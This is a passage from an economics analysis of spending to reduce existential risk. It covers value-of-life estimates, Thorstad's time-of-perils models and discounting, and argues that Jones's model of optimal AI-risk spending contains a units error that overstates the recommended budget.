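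The cautious case rests on the strict assumption that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, and the benefits to them alone, $517 billion, still exceed the programme's cost. Valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000 instead gives a benefit of $412 billion, which is barely more than the cost. At the $50,000 a year that American health researchers often use, the full programme would cost more than its benefits are worth, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still be worthwhile.

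The cut in risk matters more than anything else in the table, and it is their judgement. They defend it by imagining a large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but it isn't evidence. The estimate does leave some room for error, because the programme breaks even with a cut of 0.06 points in the cautious case, and of only 0.025 points with the central VSL and discount rate.

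A reduction of 0.5 points is harder to believe, because it is more than a quarter of the whole risk for the decade. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs goes to pandemics, which account for only 0.3 points of that risk. Even if the programme eliminated the danger of engineered pandemics, the remaining $20 billion would have to reduce the risk from nuclear war and AI by another 0.2 points. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 3% covers only pandemics from which humanity would never recover, and Shulman and Thornley think the risk of one that kills 5 billion people is higher. Even so, a reduction of 0.1 points looks like a much safer assumption than 0.5.

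The two cases imply a price of $40 billion or $8 billion for each basis point of risk removed. Both figures are above those in the Rethink Priorities scenarios (at most $5 billion) and below Jones's baseline (about $840 billion).

Passing the test also doesn't show that the programme is the right size. Suppose the first $100 billion removes 0.09 of the 0.1 points and the other $300 billion removes 0.01. In the cautious case, the first part is worth $581 billion and the second only $65 billion. The whole programme still passes, but a government that stopped after $100 billion would nearly double its net benefit. The programme could also be too small. It costs about 0.14% of American GDP a year, and if the ratio is 20, a larger programme would probably be better.

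### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones motivates his model with the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, calculated how much people should have been willing to give up. To a first approximation, the share of one year's consumption is

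δ × v × LE

where δ is the mortality rate, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and LE is the number of years that the average victim had left. They take v as 6, from EPA's VSL, and LE as 14.5. A mortality rate of 0.44% then gives 38%. Allowing for risk aversion, with θ at 2, lowers the answer to 28%. At a mortality rate of 0.81%, the same correction takes it from 70% to 41%.

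These figures are several times the 4% that Americans actually gave up. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) reports Hall and his co-authors' answer for a risk of 0.3% as almost a fifth of a year's consumption. Either people gave up much less for safety than their VSL implies, or 4% was enough to get the protection available. Jones says there is little sense that the 4% was optimal.

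The 0.3% is also the mortality that remained after people had changed their behaviour. An early projection without any response was 2.2 million American deaths, or about 0.7%, so the 4% can't be read as the price of removing a 0.3% risk. Covid's victims were also mostly old, whereas extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person. At an equal probability of death, it would destroy nearly three times as many life-years as Covid did. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that everyone could see what Covid deaths were and what lockdowns cost, while both the danger from AI and the investments that would reduce it are much less clear. The pandemic does show that a rich country can lose 4% of GDP in an emergency and recover, but it is very weak evidence of how much to spend on a danger that nobody has yet experienced.

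### Does a value for tiny risks apply to large ones?

EPA says its rules typically reduce the risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones multiplies the value of a statistical life (VSL) by a risk of 1 in 100. At a risk of 10%, the same calculation would give about a million dollars a person, which hardly anyone could pay.

Hammitt works out how fast willingness to pay should fall behind. As people spend more on safety they have less money left, and poorer people pay less for each unit of risk. If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth, a person with wealth w, a probability of survival s and a VSL of V will pay for an extra chance of survival δ until their wealth has fallen to

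w / (1 + δ/s)^(sV/w)

Here δ is the cut in risk. With wealth of $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a survival probability of 99%, the most that people would pay is:

| Risk removed | VSL times risk | If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth | If its wealth elasticity is 3 | If its wealth elasticity is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
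| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

An elasticity of 3 is at the top of existing estimates, and 10 is far above them. Hammitt doubts even the $48,600 figure, since American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year in total, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. One explanation is that people set aside a fixed part of their income for safety and won't spend more, however large the risk. But medical bills ruin many households. In one survey that Hammitt cites, people who imagined having a fatal disease valued an increase in their chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

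For a windowed risk, the correction is smaller than the table suggests, because people can pay over many years. If the same household counts ten years of income, $600,000, as its wealth, the formula gives about $91,700 for removing the 1-in-100 risk. This is 15% of its income each year, and only 8% less than simple multiplication gives. Surveys of small risks can't show whether people would accept such a cut for a decade. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case doesn't depend on the answer, because it involves cutting each person's risk by only about 1 in 1,800.

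By contrast, a very high baseline risk raises the VSL. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where a player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, because money is of little use to someone who will probably die. The effect is very small at a baseline risk of 1%, but Hammitt calculates that a 50% risk could nearly double the VSL, though people would soon run out of money to spend.

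### Should the value rise with income?

The US health department assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to real earnings, from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Most reviews find that the VSL has an income elasticity of between 0.5 and 1. But two studies that each followed one population over time found much higher elasticities, of 1.5 to 2 for American workers between 1940 and 1980 and 3 for the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016.

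In the standard model, the income elasticity of the value of life equals θ + 1/v. Lashkari notes that elasticities of 0.5 to 1 therefore imply a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. Jones sets θ at 2, which makes the elasticity about 2.2, so the value of life rises more than twice as fast as income.

An AI boom that doubled consumption would only slightly raise the value of survival for deciding how much to spend today. If a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, the doubling adds at most one more, an increase of 17%. With θ at 2, the increase is only 8%. In that case the future VSL is more than four times today's, but each dollar is worth only a quarter as much to the people who have it then. An analyst who used the higher VSL without adjusting for this would greatly exaggerate the case for spending now.

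### Is extinction as bad as the sum of the deaths?

All these calculations estimate the value of preventing extinction by adding up what each person would pay to avoid their own death. Lashkari asks whether that sum is the right measure. Most obviously, it leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent, but it may be wrong even for people now alive.

Even if people would rather share a common fate, that gives little reason to lower the value of a statistical life (VSL) for extinction. Hammitt cites a review of 19 studies in which people almost always preferred the more catastrophic of two risks to life, which suggests that they would pay less to prevent deaths that come all at once. But suppose that two people each face a 1% risk of death, and that life is worth 40% less to either of them if the other dies. Removing both risks is worth about 40% more to each person if the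 risks are independent than if the two would die together, because it also spares them the risk of grief. Yet each would pay almost the same to remove only their own independent risk as to remove the shared one. The common-fate argument therefore mostly shows that the VSL leaves out grief when deaths are scattered.

Other evidence suggests that people pay more to avoid deaths they dread. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, a survey in Taiwan found a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, compared with about $2 million for fatal lung diseases two years earlier. Shulman and Thornley think a similar premium should apply to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Hammitt is less sure, because people's answers during an epidemic may reflect panic more than considered judgement.

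A better reason to think the sum is too low is that the VSL assumes people's families will outlive them. In the standard model, the VSL depends on the difference between the value of being alive and the value of being dead, and the value of being dead includes the good that people's savings will do for their families. After extinction there are no families to inherit. If provision for heirs normally makes up for a tenth of what people lose by dying, their loss from extinction is about 11% larger than the ordinary VSL implies. Parents would presumably add far more than this for the lives of their children. A VSL based on the parents' own risk doesn't count that amount, although the children's own VSLs already cover part of it.

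Some catastrophes would kill nobody. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and an extreme concentration of economic and political power, either of which might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A VSL can't put a price on these, because it measures only what people would pay to stay alive.

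## How much do later generations and other risks change that value?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent. Counting them raises the value of preventing extinction, but by less if another catastrophe is likely to follow soon, because surviving this one would then gain humanity little time.

### If the danger never ends

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing has value after extinction. Humanity survives the next i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

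v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f·r × v/r = f·v, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When r is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future is worth less, and the two effects cancel.

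Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point from this century's risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 2%, where v is the value of one century. More ambitious measures don't add much value if the risk is high. Eliminating all risk for N centuries is worth Nv, and cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of v.

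Growth in the value of future centuries raises the value of reducing risk mainly when the risk is low. Suppose this century is worth v, the second 4v, the third 9v and so on, and the risk is the same in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000v if it is 0.2%.

### If the danger passes

In a time of perils, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, q. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q to those who reach it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

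f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·S

The part before the plus sign is the extra value during the dangerous centuries, which can't exceed f·v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth.

Take a risk of 20% in each of two centuries and 0.1% in each century after that. If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, the chance of reaching safety rises from 64% to 65.6%. Those 1.6 percentage points, times 999 centuries, are worth about 16 centuries. If the risk had stayed at 20% for ever, the same cut would have been worth a tenth of a century, so the later fall in risk makes it 160 times as valuable. (The text of Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives 160 centuries for this case, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

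The gain depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk remains afterwards. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. The first person should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

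### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk weakens the case for mitigation unless the danger is short-lived and the later risk very low, and he doubts both conditions. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies are dangerous, but later technologies will be even more powerful. Some pessimists hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect, a change far smaller than the fall in risk that pessimists need. He also disputes growth models in which richer societies become safe by spending more on protection.

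Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, relies on it. AI may be a danger that humanity faces only once, and a benign superintelligence could then remove other risks. This is speculative, but if it is right, surviving the arrival of advanced AI also lowers the risk in every later century. The same is much harder to argue for pandemics, because preventing one this decade doesn't close the laboratories that could cause another in the next.

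The reply also points out that uncertainty about the later risk raises the value of survival. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018% a year, much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%. Similarly, someone who gives the two-century time of perils only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk for ever, should value the cut in the example at about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times its value in the simple model, although nearly all of it comes from the scenario this person thinks unlikely.

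Thorstad also objects that the usual calculations contain three mistakes. One, discussed earlier, is to treat a tiny cut in cumulative risk over a billion years as a small achievement.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, which includes extinction risk from other causes and in later centuries. Thorstad shows its effect using Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1%. They assume that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% a century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50, or to $250 if the programme protects only the present century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Much of this correction would disappear if we are in a "time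 of perils", in which background risk is high now but will soon fall.

The remaining mistake, made in many calculations, is to assume that humanity will fill the Earth, or even the galaxy, to capacity. Demographers expect the population to peak by about 2100 and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only about 30 billion more people are ever born, even with 1.8 births per woman. That is a tiny fraction of the numbers in the boldest calculations, but it still matters for a budget. If those people live 80 years each and today's 8 billion people have 30 years left each, they will live ten times as many years in total as people alive today have left.

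### How long protection lasts

These models count time in centuries, which is too coarse for a ten-year window. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years and varies how long the protection lasts. In one example, the risk is 0.223% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of survival by about 0.56%. The future in this example is worth about 5,100 years of a world like today's, so the five-year reduction is worth 28.6 of those years.

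The table is for a far weaker measure, which cuts the yearly risk by one part in 10,000. Its values are in days of a world like today's, assuming the value of a year stays constant.

| Protection lasts | Constant risk | One dangerous period | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 50 years | 1.7 | 32 | 26 |
| 500 years | 11 | 76 | 62 |

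If there is a single dangerous period, extending protection from 5 to 50 years makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that protection often lasts more than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and someone else might have taken the same measure a little later. Such short-lived protection is a serious problem when the aim is to protect distant centuries, but it matters much less for a ten-year window, because the protection only has to last until the danger ends.

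A second dangerous period lowers the value of five years' protection by about 18%. Assumptions about growth matter far more. If the value of each year grows with the cube of time, as in some models of space settlement, the figures for one dangerous period become about six million times as large.

### Discounting the years after the window

Ord's model gives a distant century the same weight as this one. Most economists would give it less. With a constant hazard h, humanity is still alive t years after the window with probability e^(−ht). At a discount rate of ρ, that year also counts for only e^(−ρt) as much. If v is now the value of one year, adding up all the years gives

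v/(ρ + h)

The hazard and the discount rate both reduce the value of future years in the same way, and whichever is larger mostly determines the answer. The table shows how many years of value remain at the end of the window. The second column counts only people alive today, who have about 30 years left on average.

| Discount rate | People now alive | Everyone, later risk 20% a century | Everyone, later risk 1% | Everyone, later risk 0.1% |
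|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 448 | 9,950 | 99,950 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 309 | 909 | 990 |
| 1% | 26 | 82 | 99 | 100 |
| 3% | 20 | 31 | 33 | 33 |

Without discounting, a fall in later risk from 20% to 0.1% a century makes survival more than 220 times as valuable. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the same fall adds only 22%. A planner who discounts at 1% can therefore largely ignore the dispute over whether risk will fall after a "time of perils". If later risk is low, cutting the discount rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the value of survival tenfold, so the choice of rate can be decisive.

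Counting later generations can also determine whether any spending is worthwhile. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, the first unit of spending in the earlier worked example returned only about 0.3 units of benefit. Suppose the value of survival rises in proportion to the years in the table. At a discount rate of 1%, counting everyone raises the return to 1.2 if the later risk is 0.1% a century, and to just under 1 if it is 20%. At a discount rate of 0.1% and the lower risk, the return is about 11. Jones considers a milder version, with a single future generation.

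The rate ρ discounts well-being rather than money, so it should include only pure time preference, not the part of an ordinary discount rate that allows for people getting richer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, put the usual range in macroeconomics and finance at about 2–5% a year, and note that Stern and some other economists argue for zero on ethical grounds. At 2%, one life today counts for as much as seven lives a century from now, and at 5% for more than 130. Stern's argument is hard to answer if the question is whose well-being matters, since a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to care less about them. But a government that ignores its citizens' impatience may ask them for sacrifices they would reject. Martin and Pindyck treat the rate as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value.

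### People who may never be born

Even with a zero discount rate, preventing someone's birth is not obviously a loss. On the total view, the value of the future is the sum of everyone's well-being, so a good life that never begins counts as a loss. Some philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, defend versions of neutrality, on which creating happy people is not in itself a reason to act. After extinction, there would be no later people for whom things had gone badly. Someone who accepts neutrality would therefore use the table's column for people now alive, and the later risk would hardly matter. Thorstad accepts that neutrality might hold even when the number of possible future lives is astronomical.

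People who reject the total view can still think extinction is worse than the deaths it causes. Derek Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of humanity. One reason that doesn't depend on adding up future lives is that extinction would leave humanity's art, science and other shared projects unfinished. Nobody has a good way to convert that loss into years of consumption.

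### Other deadly risks in the same years

People who escape one danger may die of another. If two diseases each kill half of those exposed to them, a person exposed to both has a 25% chance of surviving. Curing one raises the chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Curing the other as well adds 50 points, so each cure is worth more when the other exists.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that health agencies undervalue their programmes by measuring only the effect on the targeted disease. Someone more likely to survive one disease has more reason to avoid others, so a vaccine can also reduce deaths from causes it doesn't treat. In their working paper, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, they look for this effect in data on vaccination against tetanus in newborns. But Chang,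 who builds on their theory, finds that under other conditions some health investments become substitutes, so that more of one means less of another.

Over a short window, the mathematical part of this effect is usually small. If the risk from AI is 1% and people face a separate 2% risk of extinction in the same decade, removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points instead of 1. The benefit would halve only if the other risk were 50%. Deadly risks that continue after the window matter more, because they add to h in every later year.

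### Why catastrophes can't be valued one at a time

Catastrophes that make people poorer interact differently, because the threat of one can make preventing another more valuable. Martin and Pindyck imagine two catastrophes that will each halve consumption at a future date unless prevented, with risk aversion (θ) of 2 and no discounting. If people faced only one, they would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent it. If they face both, preventing either one is worth 40%, because they expect to be poorer and each unit of consumption matters more to them. The second threat has this effect whenever θ is above 1. A background risk of extinction has the opposite effect, since it leaves less of a future to protect.

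Preventing both risks is worth 60%, less than the 80% their separate values add up to. If each costs 35% to prevent, each passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but people do best by preventing only one. Once they have paid for that, they would give at most a third of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

Choosing the best projects one by one can also fail. In another of their examples, preventing catastrophe A is the best single project, and preventing A, B and C together is better still. Yet the best choice is to prevent B and C and accept A. The only general method is to compare every combination.

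Martin and Pindyck try this with seven catastrophes, using figures they call speculative and largely illustrative. If θ is 2, society should prevent a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If θ is 4, it should add the climate catastrophe to the list and remove bioterrorism and storms. In both cases, the benefit of preventing any one of the seven alone exceeds the cost of preventing it.

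Their main model measures every loss as a fall in consumption, so it doesn't directly apply to extinction. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) also accounts for deaths, and finds that people should be willing to pay at least 10% of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because they also face the risk of economic collapse.

Programmes to prevent every kind of catastrophe compete for money. A single safety budget of 1% or 2% of GDP barely makes further sacrifices more painful, as the earlier example showed, but the effect grows as programmes are added. If society faces many catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, Martin and Pindyck calculate that it should prevent 17 of them when θ is 2, but only six when θ is 4. A government therefore needs to know what it already spends on preventing pandemics, wars and floods before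 it can set the right budget for AI.

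## What yearly spending does the Jones model recommend, and do its figures add up?

Jones leaves those other programmes out and asks only how much people should spend to reduce AI risk. Other risks, such as asteroids, could enter the model through its discount factor, but Jones expects that they would barely change the answer as long as they are small. In the baseline case, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Each year's spending would be about four times the share of GDP that the United States lost to Covid-19.

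The model's recommended spending appears to rest on a mistake in the units. Jones measures the value of survival in units of one year's consumption, but counts the cost of prevention as if people paid for one year, when they pay for ten. When the value and the cost are put in the same units, the best baseline budget is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk is above about 2.4%. At the higher risks that many AI researchers estimate, the model still supports very large budgets.

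### The one-period problem

The model has a single person who stands for everyone. This person has an income y, spends x of it on prevention during one period of T years, and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, extinction happens with probability δ(x). If it doesn't happen, the person goes on to a future worth V, which a discount factor β converts into present terms. After the window there is nothing left to prevent, so the person consumes all later income. The problem is to choose the x that maximises

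u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·βV

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c. Spending more lowers the first term and raises the chance of receiving the second. At the best budget, these two effects are equal for the last unit spent:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·βV

Here u′ is the utility of one more unit of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the risk that one more unit of spending removes. This equation, the first-order condition, is the algebraic form of the stopping rule from the worked example.

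Lashkari rewrites the equation in dollars by dividing both sides by u′, which turns βV into the value of a statistical life (VSL). At the best budget, the last dollar must therefore lower each person's risk of death by 1/VSL. If the VSL is $10 million, people should keep spending until saving one more life would cost $10 million.

Jones rearranges the condition in a different way. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′ times consumption gives, after multiplying and dividing by the remaining risk,

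s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)·c)

This is the relation given earlier, with the ratio of prevention spending to consumption on the left, and the elasticity η, the remaining risk and the value of survival on the right.

Jones uses this form as a quick rule of thumb, multiplying an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of survival of 180 to get 1.8% of GDP. The elasticity is a guess, and Lashkari's slides mark it with two question marks. Jones's own slides of July 2025 use an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which again gives 1.8%. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", but by March had softened this to "could be".

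### The calibration

To go beyond a rule of thumb, Jones uses the exponential curve described earlier. Utility is u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. When θ = 2, u′(c) = 1/c².

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (δ0) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Mitigable share (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Effectiveness (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
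| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Window (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Risk aversion (θ) | 2 | fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The 180 is $10 million divided by US consumption per person, which was about $56,000 in 2023. The average American has 40 years left to live, and ten of them would pass before the risk arrives, which reduces the figure to 135. Discounting over those ten years reduces it further, to 122.

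Only half of the 1% risk is mitigable, so the mitigable loss (B) is 0.005 × 122, or 0.61 years of consumption. This is the most that prevention could gain in the baseline case. According to Jones's August 2025 slides, an effectiveness of 0.5 means that spending a year's GDP on prevention cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. The productivity k is then 0.693.

With these functions, Jones's first-order condition becomes

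e^(kTs) = kT × B × (1 − s)²

At the baseline, kT is 6.93. If s is 0.158, the left side of Jones's equation is e^1.095, or 2.99, and the right side is 6.93 × 0.61 × 0.709, or 3.00. So the published 15.8% does solve the equation, but the equation itself has a problem.

### The published results

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year removes two thirds of the mitigable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. When Jones changes one input at a time, the best budget ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 23.2%, if the baseline risk is 2%. Halving the baseline risk from 1% to 0.5% gives a budget of 8.3%.

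The highest figure, 29.5%, comes from adding one future generation. Jones assumes that it has as many people as are alive now and that each life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has about twice as long to live. Jones describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of survival, but tripling 122 gives a budget of 27.4%. Getting 29.5% requires leaving the future people's 360 years out of the ageing adjustment, so that only the present generation loses ten years to the wait. That is reasonable, because someone born after the window has a whole life ahead.

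Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from the ranges in the table. Two further sets of simulations added the future generation or let the baseline risk go as high as 10%.

| Simulations | Average best budget | No spending | At least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| With one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
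| With a risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The simulations where the best budget is zero mostly combine a low risk with ineffective prevention. Very few simulations have a best budget between zero and 1% of GDP, because in Jones's equation the best budget rises steeply once any spending is worthwhile.

These results date from March 2025, and Jones revised the paper that September without changing the headline figures. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the average of slightly more than 8% and the finding that the best amount to spend is zero in about a third of the simulations. The paper is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In its abstract, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

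### Checking the baseline

The simplest check is to compare cost and benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction of 0.33 percentage points, multiplied by 122 years of consumption, is worth 0.41 years of consumption. People would therefore pay almost four times what the protection is worth to them.

A person who normally consumes $56,000 a year would give up about $88,000 over the decade. The protection is worth about $23,000, a third of a percent of $6.8 million (the $10 million value of a life, adjusted for ageing and discounting). Discounting the later payments at 1% a year would lower the cost by only about 4%. Allowing for risk aversion would raise the cost, because each dollar matters more to a person living on 84% of normal consumption.

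No level of effectiveness could justify spending 15.8% a year, because removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only 1.22 years of consumption, or 12.2% a year over the decade. The 15.8% is also above the 5–10% of income a year in Jones's own introduction. The introduction's calculation does divide by the length of the window, and its figure for eliminating the whole risk is lower than the full model's figure for eliminating a third of it.

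Lashkari's dollar version reaches the same conclusion without using the window. In the baseline case, at the initial rate of risk reduction, spending $56,000 per person would lower each person's risk by about 0.35 percentage points. Saving one statistical life at that rate costs about $16 million, but each life saved is worth $6.8 million in present terms, so even the first dollar isn't worth spending. When spending reaches 15.8% a year, two thirds of the mitigable risk is gone and saving a life costs about $48 million.

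In all twelve cases that Jones reports, the budget costs more than the protection is worth, so this result is not peculiar to the baseline.

| Case | Published yearly budget | Cost over the window (years of consumption) | Value of the risk removed (years of consumption) | Recomputed yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0 |
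| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | 2.32 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Mitigable share 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mitigable share 0.8 | 20.8% | 2.08 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Effectiveness 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0 |
| VSL $5 million | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0 |
| VSL $15 million | 20.2% | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Window 5 years | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Window 20 years | 10.2% | 2.04 | 0.28 | 0 |
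| One future generation | 29.5% | 2.95 | 1.95 | 4.9% |

### Where the factor of ten comes from

The probable source is a footnote on how Jones converts effectiveness into the model's units. The footnote sets one year's GDP equal to 1/T, because a period is T years long. In the baseline case, an income of 1 therefore means ten years of income, and spending 15.8% of it means spending 1.58 years' worth. This is why the exponent in the risk curve is kTs and not ks. Elsewhere, Jones sets the value of life at 180 by dividing $10 million by one year's consumption. If a unit of income is ten years' worth, the value of life should be 18.

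The model could also be read with an income of 1 meaning one year's income. Then 180 is correct, and so is kTs, since ten years of spending at a rate s add up to 10s. But u(y − x) then covers only one year of the window. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for one year lowers welfare as much as losing 0.19 years of normal consumption, so the benefit of 0.41 appears to exceed the loss. But people give up that consumption in all ten years, so the total loss is 1.88, which is more than the benefit.

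On a third possible reading, x is a single payment, which Jones's slides call a "one-time investment". At the stated effectiveness, a single payment of 15.8% of one year's GDP would remove only about a tenth of the mitigable risk, instead of two thirds. The first dollar would still cost more than it brought in, so all three readings give the same answer in the baseline case.

The mismatch is easiest to see in an approximation that Jones offers as intuition. When spending is small, the best yearly share is roughly

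s ≈ B − 1/(ξT)

With Jones's rounded numbers, this is 0.60 − 0.20, which would mean spending 40% of GDP. But the two figures cover different periods, so one can't be subtracted directly from the other. The 0.60 is the total people would pay over the whole window to remove all the mitigable risk, as a share of one year's GDP, while the 0.20 is a share of GDP in every year. Spread over ten years, the 0.60 becomes 0.06 a year, and 0.06 − 0.20 is negative, so the best budget is zero.

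Jones's test for whether to spend anything has the same problem. Jones multiplies ξT by B, gets 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and concludes that spending is worthwhile because 3 is well above 1. T doesn't belong in the test, because a longer window allows more years of spending but each of those years also costs money. Without T, the result is 0.3, or 0.42 with the exact k in place of ξ, both below 1.

Neither economist who commented on the paper objected to the units. Lashkari questioned the elasticity, the survey evidence on risk and the treatment of extinction as a sum of deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, found the central message "incontrovertible" and used Jones's $7.5 million for a life ten years from now as a benchmark for spending on asteroid defence. The problem with the units is easy to miss because each input is reasonable by itself, and a result of 15.8% is surprising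 but not absurd compared with a 4% loss in the pandemic.

### The recomputed budget

Counting all the years of spending means multiplying the utility of consumption during the window by T. The problem becomes

T·u(1 − s) + (1 − δ)·βV

with income of 1 meaning one year's income. Differentiating gives T on both sides, and it cancels everywhere except in the exponent:

e^(kTs) = k × B × (1 − s)²

This is Jones's condition with the right side divided by T. At zero spending, it reduces to the earlier test that kB must be above 1. In the baseline case, kB is 0.693 × 0.61, or 0.42, so each of the first dollars spent would return 42 cents.

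Since kB is proportional to the baseline risk, the break-even risk is 1% divided by 0.42, or about 2.4% over ten years. Above that, the best budget rises quickly with the risk.

| Baseline risk over ten years | Best yearly budget | Total cost (years of consumption) | Risk removed (percentage points) | Value of the risk removed (years of consumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
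| 3% | 2.7% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
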